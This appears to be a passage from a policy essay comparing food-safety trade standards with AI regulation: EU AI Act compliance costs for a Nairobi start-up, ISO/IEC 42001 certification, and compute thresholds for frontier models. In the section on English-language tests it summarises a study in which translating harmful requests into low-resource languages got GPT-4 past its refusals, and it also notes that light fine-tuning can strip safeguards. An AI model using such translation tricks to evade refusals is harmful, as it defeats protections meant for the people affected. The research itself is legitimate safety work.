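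So a strict standard does not force exporters to abandon small farms, but it does seem to require someone to pay for a great deal of supervision. In Madagascar, a dominant buyer with supermarket contracts paid for it. Farmers who depend on one buyer have little protection if it leaves or lowers the price it pays.

Maertens and Swinnen cite two conflicting estimates of how far small growers' share of Kenya's vegetable exports fell. Jaffee estimated a fall from 45% in the mid-1980s to 27% in 2002, while Dolan and Humphrey estimated a fall from 75% to 18% in a decade. Jaffee also estimated that six companies controlled 90% of the export volume. Most of this decline probably came before GlobalGAP reached Kenyan growers, so the standard can't be the main cause, though supermarkets' earlier demands may have been. Humphrey, McCulloch and Ota found in 2004 that Kenyan households in export horticulture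 were better off than those outside it, whether they had contracts or worked on estates. This matches the result from Senegal and has the same weakness, because comparing exporting households with others doesn't show how they would have done under looser standards.

### Seafood rules in the United States

A single rule that affects many countries at once makes a better test. In 1997 the United States required seafood processors, at home and abroad, to follow the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) system. Processors must identify the steps at which fish could become unsafe, such as chilling, and monitor and record each one. Anders and Caswell, in *Standards as Barriers Versus Standards as Catalysts*, used a gravity model like the one in the aflatoxin studies to compare US seafood imports from 33 countries between 1990 and 2004, before and after the rule.

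As a group, the 24 developing countries sold significantly less after the rule than the model predicted. The nine developed countries sold a significantly larger volume, though the rise in the value of their sales was not significant. This supports the view that standards are barriers, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Anders and Caswell describe the developing countries' loss as 0.75%. But their equation predicts the logarithm of imports, so a coefficient of −0.75 means that sales were about 47% of what they would otherwise have been. That is hard to believe, given that US imports from developing countries grew over the period.

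The estimate for all countries together went from −0.60 to −0.04, and was no longer statistically significant, when an exporter's size was measured by its total exports instead of its seafood trade and countries were grouped by region. Because the rule began for everyone at the same time, the model cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the seafood trade after 1997.

Their estimates for individual countries are more informative because they can show which exporters did well relative to others. The table counts the countries whose sales to the United States, according to those estimates, rose or fell because of the rule between 1998 and 2004.

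| Exporters, by sales to the US in 1997 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, among the 15 largest | 8 | 3 |
| Developing, among the 18 smaller | 2 | 11 |
| Developed, among the 15 largest | 4 | 0 |
| Developed, among the 18 smaller | 2 | 3 |

A country's size as an exporter predicts whether it gained or lost much better than its level of development does. Thailand gained 37% and Indonesia 64%, while Norway lost 64% and Peru 68%. Among the poorer countries, India, the 12th-largest supplier, gained 52%, and Bangladesh, the 14th, lost 32%. Anders and Caswell conclude that the rule was a catalyst for large, established exporting countries and a barrier for small ones. The fixed-cost model predicts roughly this pattern if countries also have fixed costs, such as paying for the inspectors and laboratories that their processors need.

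The study has no data on individual firms, so it can't show whether small processors in Thailand did as well as large ones. It also offers little evidence about the poorest countries, since the only African exporter it covers is South Africa.

### Survivors, small firms and consumers at home

People drew up the list of successes that opened this section after the exporters had succeeded, so it would leave out a country that tried to meet the same standards and failed. The seafood data also make the list itself look less solid. Thailand did well, but Nicaragua, whose shrimp industry appears among the success stories, lost about 11% of its seafood sales to the United States.

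Selection also happens within countries. The number of vegetable exporters in Senegal fell from 27 in 2000 to 20 in 2005, and some of the smaller ones were among those that left. When the weakest firms leave, an industry's average quality rises even if no firm improves. The World Bank cites a study of Chile in which stricter technical regulations raised quality mainly by moving sales from low-quality firms to better ones. In the catalyst view, by contrast, the firms themselves improve.

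Long-run data offer the case little support. An International Monetary Fund index, which infers the quality of exports from their prices, shows that only a few East Asian economies, notably China and South Korea, came much closer to rich countries' export quality between 1960 and 2014. Sub-Saharan Africa's exports were of lower quality in the mid-2010s than in the 1960s. Many things besides standards affect the index, but if foreign standards reliably pushed poor exporters to improve, one would expect it to show some sign of that.

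Judging by Senegal and Kenya, workers often share in the gains from standards, but small exporters and small farms often don't. Maertens and Swinnen regard this as a success because their concern is poverty, and a landless family may well prefer a wage to a contract it could never have won. Someone who cares about whether a country builds its own exporting firms would see the same figures as a loss. The wage gains may not reach the whole economy, either. In Costa Rica, according to the World Bank, higher wages in certified sectors came with lower wages elsewhere.

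Supporters also expect foreign standards to make food safer in the exporting country, but there is little evidence that they do. In Madagascar, 93% of contract farmers changed how they grew other crops after signing, and their rice yields were 64% higher on plots that had been under contract. These are gains in farming skill, and the survey did not measure residues in the food that farmers ate or sold locally. The World Bank notes that countries usually export better goods than they sell at home, and that few studies of standards measure product quality directly. A packing house can meet EU limits for one line of beans without making local food any safer, and can make it less safe by selling the rejected beans locally.

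### What the pooled studies find

*The effects of non-tariff measures on agri-food trade* (Santeramo and Lamonaca, 2018) collects 62 papers from 1990 to 2017, with 1,362 estimates of how non-tariff measures affect trade in food and farm goods. The *Journal of Agricultural Economics* published a revised version in 2019. The 2018 version classifies each paper by its main finding. Of the first 54 papers in its alphabetical list, 29 found a negative effect, 18 a mixed one, 4 none and 3 a positive one.

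Negative results are much more common than positive ones, but the count overstates how much independent evidence there is. Six of the 18 mixed papers have the same author, and two of the negative ones come from the team that made the aflatoxin forecast. The labels are also crude, since Anders and Caswell's paper counts as negative although 16 of the 33 countries it studied gained.

The effect of standards on trade depends partly on the type of rule. In the studies that Santeramo and Lamonaca review, limits on pesticide and other residues tend to reduce trade, technical regulations tend to increase it, and food safety rules as a whole can do either. Rules that rich countries apply to poor ones usually reduce trade, while rules between rich countries can reduce or increase it. Researchers who convert a rule into an equivalent tariff, or measure the share of trade it covers, tend to find harm,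 while those who record whether a rule exists, or count the rules, find both harm and benefit. Two studies of food safety rules and meat trade between rich countries reached opposite results, one using broad product categories and the other narrow ones. Publication also affects the reported findings, perhaps because journals prefer significant results or those that fit a popular theory.

The balance of evidence is clearer for Africa. Santeramo and Lamonaca (2019), in *On the impact of non-tariff measures on trade performances*, pooled studies of African food and farm trade and found that negative effects prevail.

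The rules may also affect established and new exporters differently. *On Non-Tariff Measures and Changes in Trade Routes* (Santeramo, 2019) examines food safety rules in 19 large and mid-sized economies between 1990 and 2017. The rules tended to increase trade between countries that already traded with each other and to discourage new trading relationships. That would explain how both sides can find good examples, since the success stories come from established exporters and trade that never started leaves no case to study. But Fiankor and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their three African countries.

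The World Bank's review of the literature also finds that a country's exports tend to rise when its own firms adopt standards, but that developing countries' exports generally fall when importing countries introduce new ones. The exception is when importers adopt an international standard or recognise one another's rules. The catalyst view is likely to hold best in these cases, because a single standard that opens many markets gives an exporter more sales over which to spread *F*.

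Maertens and Swinnen have become more cautious. In a later review, they and Beghin call the evidence mixed on whether standards help or hinder trade and development, because the effects are complex and depend on the case.

More recent data suggest that the effect of standards on exports varies with the exporting country's income. *Trade Barriers or Safety Standards*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Foreign Trade, covers fruit exports from 42 countries to 40 importers between 1996 and 2023. Each additional pesticide limit in an importing country lowered exports from lower-middle-income countries by 0.61% and raised those from richer countries by 0.71%.

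## The case that AI standards will repeat the exclusion

There is no trade record for AI, so any claim that AI standards will shut out poorer sellers is a forecast. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes this forecast most bluntly. It argues that developed countries usually set the standards and build the evaluation systems first, which "raises the compliance and participation costs for late-developing countries", but it gives no figure for these costs. Experts from several countries wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Several contributors work for companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have their own interest in whose standards are adopted.

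*Position* objects more to the number of rules than to their strictness. The EU, China and the United States regulate similar systems in different ways, and the paper calls the result "structural fragmentation that functions as a non-tariff barrier". This is the fixed-cost argument again, with firms paying *F* in every market.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* links the worry to the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries, which could leave poorer countries with rules that don't fit their needs. Copying a rule could help exporters, though. Fernandes and colleagues found that pesticide limits kept firms out of foreign markets when they were stricter than the limits at home. If Kenya adopted the EU's AI rules, Kenyan exporters would face few extra requirements in the EU, but firms that sell only in Kenya would have to meet the rules too.

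In *AI and the Global South*, a research paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Danish (2026) worries more about dependence than about lost exports. Danish fears that developing countries will supply data and cheap labour to the AI economy while the profits go elsewhere, and recommends that each country write its own mix of broad and sector-specific rules. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the complaint about fragmentation, because a small exporter would have many more rulebooks to study.

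Governments of developing countries have also asked for a larger role in writing AI rules, Reuters reported, and China, an upper-middle-income country, has complained about the EU AI Act at the WTO. But asking for a larger role isn't evidence of lost sales. The forecast is easier to judge by looking at how one law would affect one firm.

### A Nairobi start-up under the EU AI Act

The Kenyan start-up from the first section sells German employers a hiring tool based on an American company's model. Kenya is a lower-middle-income country, so the start-up is the kind of exporter the argument is about.

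The Act applies to the start-up even if it has no office in Europe. Article 2 of the current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever that company is. The article also covers a foreign company if someone in the EU uses the system's output, so the start-up can't avoid the Act by running the program in Nairobi and emailing the rankings to Germany. Giving the program away under an open-source licence wouldn't help either, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't extend to high-risk systems.

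The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. One is employment, which includes software that filters or ranks job applicants. Another is access to essential services, which includes credit scoring, so a Nairobi company that sold a credit-scoring tool to a bank in Madrid would also fall under the high-risk rules. The Act exempts some minor tools in the listed areas, but never those that profile individuals, as applicant-ranking and credit-scoring tools do.

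The start-up then has these duties:

| Duty | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify how the tool could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and keep reviewing them while the tool is on sale |
| Data | Use training and test data that represent the people whom the employer will rank |
| Technical documentation | Write a file on the tool's design, data, tests and limits, and keep it for ten years |
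| Logging | Make the tool record its own operation automatically |
| Instructions | Tell the employer how accurate the tool is and where it fails |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy and security | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and protect the tool against errors and attacks |
| Quality management | Have written procedures for all of this, including for reporting serious incidents |

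The data duty is harder for a foreign seller than for a local one. The data must suit the place where the client will use the tool, so a program trained on Kenyan CVs would need German ones. A rival in Berlin probably already has German clients and, through them, the data. The Act makes the American model less of an obstacle by requiring its developer to give documentation to companies that build on it.

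Once the start-up has done this work, it signs a declaration that the tool complies, puts the CE mark on it and registers it in an EU database. Because it is outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative inside the EU before it sells anything. The representative checks that the paperwork exists, keeps copies for ten years and deals with the authorities. It must end the arrangement if the start-up breaks the rules. A Canadian competitor would also have the cost of a representative, unlike a German one.

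None of these duties applies to the hiring tool yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope, the European federation of leasing companies, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which made the burden "heavier than expected".

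*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal scholar's critique, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly bought time. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European banks were glad of the extra time. The rules therefore seem burdensome even to rich companies with large legal departments, which suggests that the burden isn't limited to poor countries, though a start-up with ten employees has far less capacity to handle it.

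### What compliance might cost

Published estimates of compliance costs differ mostly in what they count. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected that bringing a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that verifying it would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues (2021), who did the supporting study for the Commission, put the cost for a system of that size at €29,277 a year. Their figure is closer to a maximum because they added up the work that each requirement would create for a company that was doing none of it already.

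A cost estimate of about €29,300 a year per system still circulates, for example in the Korean news report *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission, but the origin of that range is hard to trace.

Quality management can cost much more than the other duties. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The table shows the yearly EU sales that the start-up would need to break even, using the formula from the first section, *F* divided by the margin. Both margins are invented. The higher one reflects the low cost of copying software, though this start-up also pays the American company whenever a client uses the tool.

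| Annual cost | Sales needed at a 20% margin | Sales needed at a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One system, €29,300 | €146,500 | €48,800 |
| One system plus upkeep of quality management, €100,700 | €503,500 | €167,800 |

Suppose the start-up sells €300,000 a year in the EU. At the 20% margin it could afford the first cost, but the second would leave it losing €40,700 a year. At the 60% margin it would keep €79,300 a year after the second cost, and would take about two and a half to a little over four years to recover the cost of setting up the system. Whether the Act excludes this firm therefore depends largely on its margin and on how much quality management the authorities expect of it.

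The estimates are also based on the 2021 proposal, which lawmakers later changed, and on European wages. Most of the work is writing, testing and record-keeping, which a team in Nairobi can do for less. But European lawyers and the EU representative will charge European prices, and the start-up will need more of their help than a Berlin rival would.

The Omnibus lowers the largest of these costs. Under the original Act, only microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million) could set up a simplified quality-management system. The Omnibus extends this option to all small and medium-sized firms. The Act now uses the EU's standard definition of these firms, which depends on staff numbers and finances, not location. So the Nairobi start-up appears to qualify for both the simplified system and a simplified form of technical documentation.

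Other help is for firms with a base in Europe. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision, but only if they have a registered office or a branch in the EU. A sandbox would be especially useful to a newcomer that doesn't know how German regulators interpret the law. National authorities must also offer small firms training and advice. A Kenyan firm can read whatever the authorities publish, but the authorities have little reason to seek out that firm.

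### The counterpoint about outside assessors

The Act spares the start-up the outside assessment that a bean exporter can't avoid. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, describes two ways to prove that a high-risk system complies. The company can assess itself and sign a declaration, or it can go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.

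In seven of the eight listed areas, including employment and credit, the company assesses itself. For biometrics, such as face recognition, it needs a notified body unless it has followed the EU's official technical standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment for that product, which often involves an outside body.

This is a serious objection to the comparison with food, because the Nairobi start-up doesn't need the accredited laboratory or foreign auditor that made proving compliance so expensive for distant exporters. If the Act were the only hurdle, the start-up would face mainly the fixed cost of compliance, most of which a small firm in Portugal would also face.

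But a firm can only assess itself if it knows what level it must reach. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for the Act's high-risk duties. If a company follows such a standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Until the standards it needs are in place, the company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. Kuch and Kirmes note that testers lack agreed measures and thresholds for properties such as bias and robustness.

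The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of the men and 250 of the women are qualified. The tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex, so it picks 380 men and 275 women.

The tool passes one common measure, equalized odds, because it makes errors at the same rate for both groups. It fails another, disparate impact, which compares the two selection rates. The women's rate is 72% of the men's, below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The Act doesn't specify which measure to use. The start-up may have to guess, while a large company can pay lawyers and statisticians to defend its choice.

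If the start-up guesses wrong, it could be fined for breaking the high-risk duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two limits. With a turnover of €300,000, the start-up would pay at most €9,000. An order to withdraw the tool from the market would hurt it more, as would a client refusing to take the risk.

### The certificates buyers ask for

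Self-assessment may not be enough for that client. German employers have duties of their own under the Act when they use a high-risk system. If an employer is choosing between a well-known supplier and a ten-person company in Nairobi, a declaration that the Nairobi company signed itself offers little reassurance. The employer may ask for an independent certificate even though the law doesn't require one.

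The AI standard most likely to repeat the exclusion is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, published it in December 2023. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, companies must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certifiers, not ISO, do the audits, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what those certifiers must be able to do.

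The certificate covers the organisation and doesn't show that a particular hiring tool is accurate or fair. Kuch and Kirmes still expect it to be useful evidence in tenders and international trade. They call such certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, because testers don't yet have agreed ways to check those systems directly.

Buyers could then require the certificate from suppliers, as supermarkets do with their food standards. *Position* describes how the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, became a practical requirement in the United States through a presidential order and government purchasing rules. It recommends the same route for AI risk labels. Purchasing rules work faster than treaties, but they leave a small foreign seller with no one to appeal to. WTO committees hear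 complaints about governments' measures, which don't include a German employer's list of approved suppliers.

Early evidence on who holds the certificate fits the fixed-cost model. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its certification in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later. The cost of annual audits is trivial for a company of that size.

The certificate's cost to a small firm is less clear. The World Bank priced ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, at a few thousand dollars at most. ISO/IEC 42001 probably costs more for now because qualified auditors are scarce. Britain's national accreditation body accredited the British Standards Institution, one of the world's best-known certifiers, to certify firms against it only in January 2026. As with other standards, preparation is likely to cost more than the audit.

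Counts of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by country would show whether poorer countries are falling behind, but ISO's annual survey doesn't yet provide them. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary, lists standards with as many as 1,474,118 certificates (ISO 9001) and as few as 26 (a standard for the oil and gas industry), but not ISO/IEC 42001. The most closely related standard listed is ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard that software buyers often ask for, with 96,709 certificates. Ethiopia has a shortage of ISO 9001 auditors, so auditors for a newer and more specialised standard are unlikely to be easy to find there.

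The International Chamber of Commerce, a global business association, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that international standards like this one lower barriers for small firms because one solution can satisfy both customers and regulators. That would be right if the EU accepted the international standard as proof of compliance. But the chamber also warns that the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC may produce overlapping and slightly different requirements, and that ISO standards remain voluntary in Europe unless the European bodies adopt them. CEN and CENELEC have drafted a separate quality-management standard for the Act. The Nairobi start-up could therefore pay for an ISO certificate to satisfy its client and for a second set of procedures to satisfy the law.

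### Tests built mainly in English

Many of the tests that developers use to evaluate AI models were first written in English, and critics see this as another way for standards to favour rich countries. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used multiple-choice test for language models and found that 84.9% of the questions that needed geographic knowledge were about North America or Europe. A model can therefore do well on such a test while knowing little about countries elsewhere, such as Kenya.

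Safety tests can have the same gap. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) took harmful requests that the model would normally refuse and translated them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful answers to 79% of the requests. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a good safety score in English may not carry over to other languages.

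Developers and governments have started to fill the gap. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies whose members include Kenya, jointly tested models in ten languages, one of them Swahili.

English tests are a small problem for the Nairobi start-up's exports, because its clients are German, so it needs tests in German, and English is an official language in Kenya. The harm is more likely within Kenya. If Kenyan hospitals or banks rely on a certificate that a foreign product earned through tests in English, they learn little about how it treats customers who write in Swahili or Luo. A Kenyan developer whose product works well in those languages also gets no credit for it from an English test. Local firms could therefore lose sales in their own market, which is a different loss from the one in the groundnut and seafood studies.

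### Who writes the AI standards

Representation on standards committees matters because the drafters decide which languages, risks and types of company to consider. According to the World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?*, high-income countries take part in an average of 228 international standards committees, and low-income countries in 20. These figures cover all subjects, so they reflect general capacity to take part rather than attendance at meetings on AI.

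The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 is open to every national standards body that belongs to ISO or the IEC, and India, a lower-middle-income country, takes part. Membership gives a country a vote, but influencing a draft takes engineers who can read hundreds of pages and attend meetings for several years. Large technology companies can pay many such people.

Participation in the wider politics of AI is also uneven. According to a UN count cited by the World Internet Conference, seven of the UN's 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. But these initiatives are mainly declarations and principles, and signing one doesn't change the requirements a hiring tool must meet.

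For the Nairobi start-up, the European committees matter more than any of these, because they write the harmonised standards that make it easier to comply with the Act. The voting members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of European countries, so Kenya's standards body has no vote there, however many experts it trains. The International Chamber of Commerce wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible, which would move the decisions to a forum where Kenya can vote. Even there, a low-income country that joined the AI committee would be using one of its 20 or so committee places, and the same few experts may also have to cover food, building materials and medical supplies.

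## The case that frontier rules reach few lower-income firms, and the risk to buyers instead

The Nairobi start-up's costs all come from rules on AI products. Rules on frontier developers apply only above a size threshold, and people who reject the comparison with food put most weight on that difference. A pesticide limit applies even to a farmer with half a hectare, whereas a frontier rule applies only to developers of very large models, so the compliance cost, *F*, is zero for everyone else. When California's legislators passed the state's frontier law, SB 53, in 2025, their aims included "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

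Others reply that lower-income countries mostly buy frontier AI, so they could lose access to it even if none of their firms has to comply.

### How the thresholds work

Most frontier rules measure a model's size by the computing power that went into training it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

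Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

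The table shows the thresholds in the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Within each jurisdiction, each row adds to the duties in the row above it.

| Who is covered | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data, appoint an EU representative | Since August 2025 |
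| EU: models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Since August 2025 |
| California and New York: frontier developers, above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |
| California and New York: large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | Same dates |

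The EU's thresholds are partly flexible. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, 10^23 FLOP is a guide, and a smaller model can count as general-purpose if it performs a wide enough range of tasks. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

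On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine model developers. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On paper, even a small model developer could be fined up to €15 million (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), compared with at most €9,000 for the Nairobi start-up.

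Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers replaced New York's original test for large developers with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026. Developers still have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York also requires large developers to help pay for the office that supervises them. Both laws could change, because President Trump told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

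### Who is above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. All the developers are American or Chinese except Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. Only two of the models for which Epoch gives a figure, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, exceed 10^26. The United States and China still account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models, according to Epoch data through August 2026 in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

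India is probably the lower-income country closest to the thresholds. In early 2026 the Indian company Sarvam AI released two models that it had trained from scratch on computing power provided by a government programme (Sarvam AI, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*). The larger one has 106 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for each token (Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). If Sarvam trained it on as much text as Meta used for Llama, the formula gives about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nine times the EU's lower threshold, less than a tenth of its upper one and less than 1% of the American one. The estimate excludes any training after the main run, which would raise it somewhat.

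Sarvam could build a larger model. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, the company trained its models on at least 4,096 H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, the chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks but would need nearly two years to reach 10^26. So an Indian developer could soon face the EU's full set of frontier duties, but is much further from the threshold in the American laws.

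Money is the larger obstacle. BharatGen, a group of Indian universities and research institutes, received 989 crore rupees (roughly $100 million) from the same government programme, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost a hundred times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A well-funded start-up in Lagos or Dhaka could afford to train a model at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*. The Commission counts a download as a sale on the EU market, so Sarvam probably has obligations there already. Because it gives its models away under an open-source licence, it should be exempt from the documentation requirements and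 from appointing a representative, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A developer that charged for its model would lose the exemptions. Frontier rules therefore reach a few lower-income developers, though the obligations at this level are mostly paperwork.

A fixed threshold will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). Some of those will probably come from India. California's revenue test would exempt a small Indian company from the heavier duties, but not a subsidiary of a large conglomerate, because the law counts the whole group's revenue.

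### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its developer

The Nairobi start-up might want to fine-tune the American model, which means training it further on its own examples. Doing so is unlikely to give it Meta's or OpenAI's legal duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original model poses systemic risk and the firm can't find out how much computing power went into it, the firm may use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

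Suppose the start-up fine-tunes Llama 3.1-405B on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 100 million tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold, a third of the original computing power, is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much. Even a firm that exceeded it would only have to document its own changes and the new training data. The start-up would still have its duties as the seller of a hiring tool.

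The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their one-third test also has a safety weakness, because computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and the test would miss it.

California's wording is less clear. The law adds the computing power of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, and that rule alone might make anyone who fine-tunes a model above 10^26 FLOP a frontier developer. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the start-up has not. New York copied both passages. If a court did count the start-up as a frontier developer, its revenue would still be too low for the heavier tier, but it would have to publish a short document about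 the model and report serious incidents.

### Safety tests that someone else pays for

Frontier rules can help countries that have no frontier developers. A hospital in Kumasi, Ghana, that uses an American model benefits from the tests the developer ran to comply with EU or California rules, and pays only a tiny share of their cost. Some governments also test models themselves. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes how the British institute evaluates models and argues that such work could feed into international standards. Few lower-income countries could pay for tests like these.

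The risks cross borders too. SB 53 concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. An epidemic that began elsewhere could do more harm in Ghana than in California, since Ghana has fewer hospital beds and less money for vaccines.

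Europe's aflatoxin limit protected Europeans but may have left the most contaminated nuts for people in the exporting country to eat. AI safety rules work better for buyers in lower-income countries when companies sell the same model everywhere, as they often do, because a safer version then reaches Ghana as well. But the AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model only within the EU. A company could stop selling the model in Germany and keep selling it in Ghana, whose regulator might not have the staff to object.

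Lower-income governments may also learn little from the incident reports these rules require. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and state officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law doesn't mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. The reports that developers must publish are more useful to a buyer abroad. They must list the languages a model supports, for example, so the hospital can check for Twi.

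### The reply that buyers could lose access

These benefits don't matter to a country that can't get the model. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, countries outside the main AI powers depend on systems that companies built for other places, because they can't afford to train their own. (The "Global Majority" is a wider group than lower-income countries.) For many people, the first obstacle is internet access, which only 27% of people in low-income countries have. Withholding a model would mainly hurt the banks, hospitals, software firms and officials that already use these tools.

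The clearest example so far of the risk to buyers came from the US government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

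A bank in Lagos that had built its fraud checks on one of Anthropic's models would have had to do without it for nineteen days. That would be a serious problem if the bank had no substitute, but a minor one if it could switch to an older model. The executive order may harm foreign buyers less. If developers hold back a finished model for the whole period, American and foreign buyers alike get it a month late. Poorer countries would be at a disadvantage only if the government let developers serve some customers earlier than others. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

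A developer may choose to offer a model that is very good at finding software security flaws to a small group of trusted customers first, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. The Lagos bank runs much of the same software as a bank in New York, but it is less likely to be in that group. If left out, it would be among the last to fix its flaws, so a precaution that makes the world safer on average could leave it more exposed than before.

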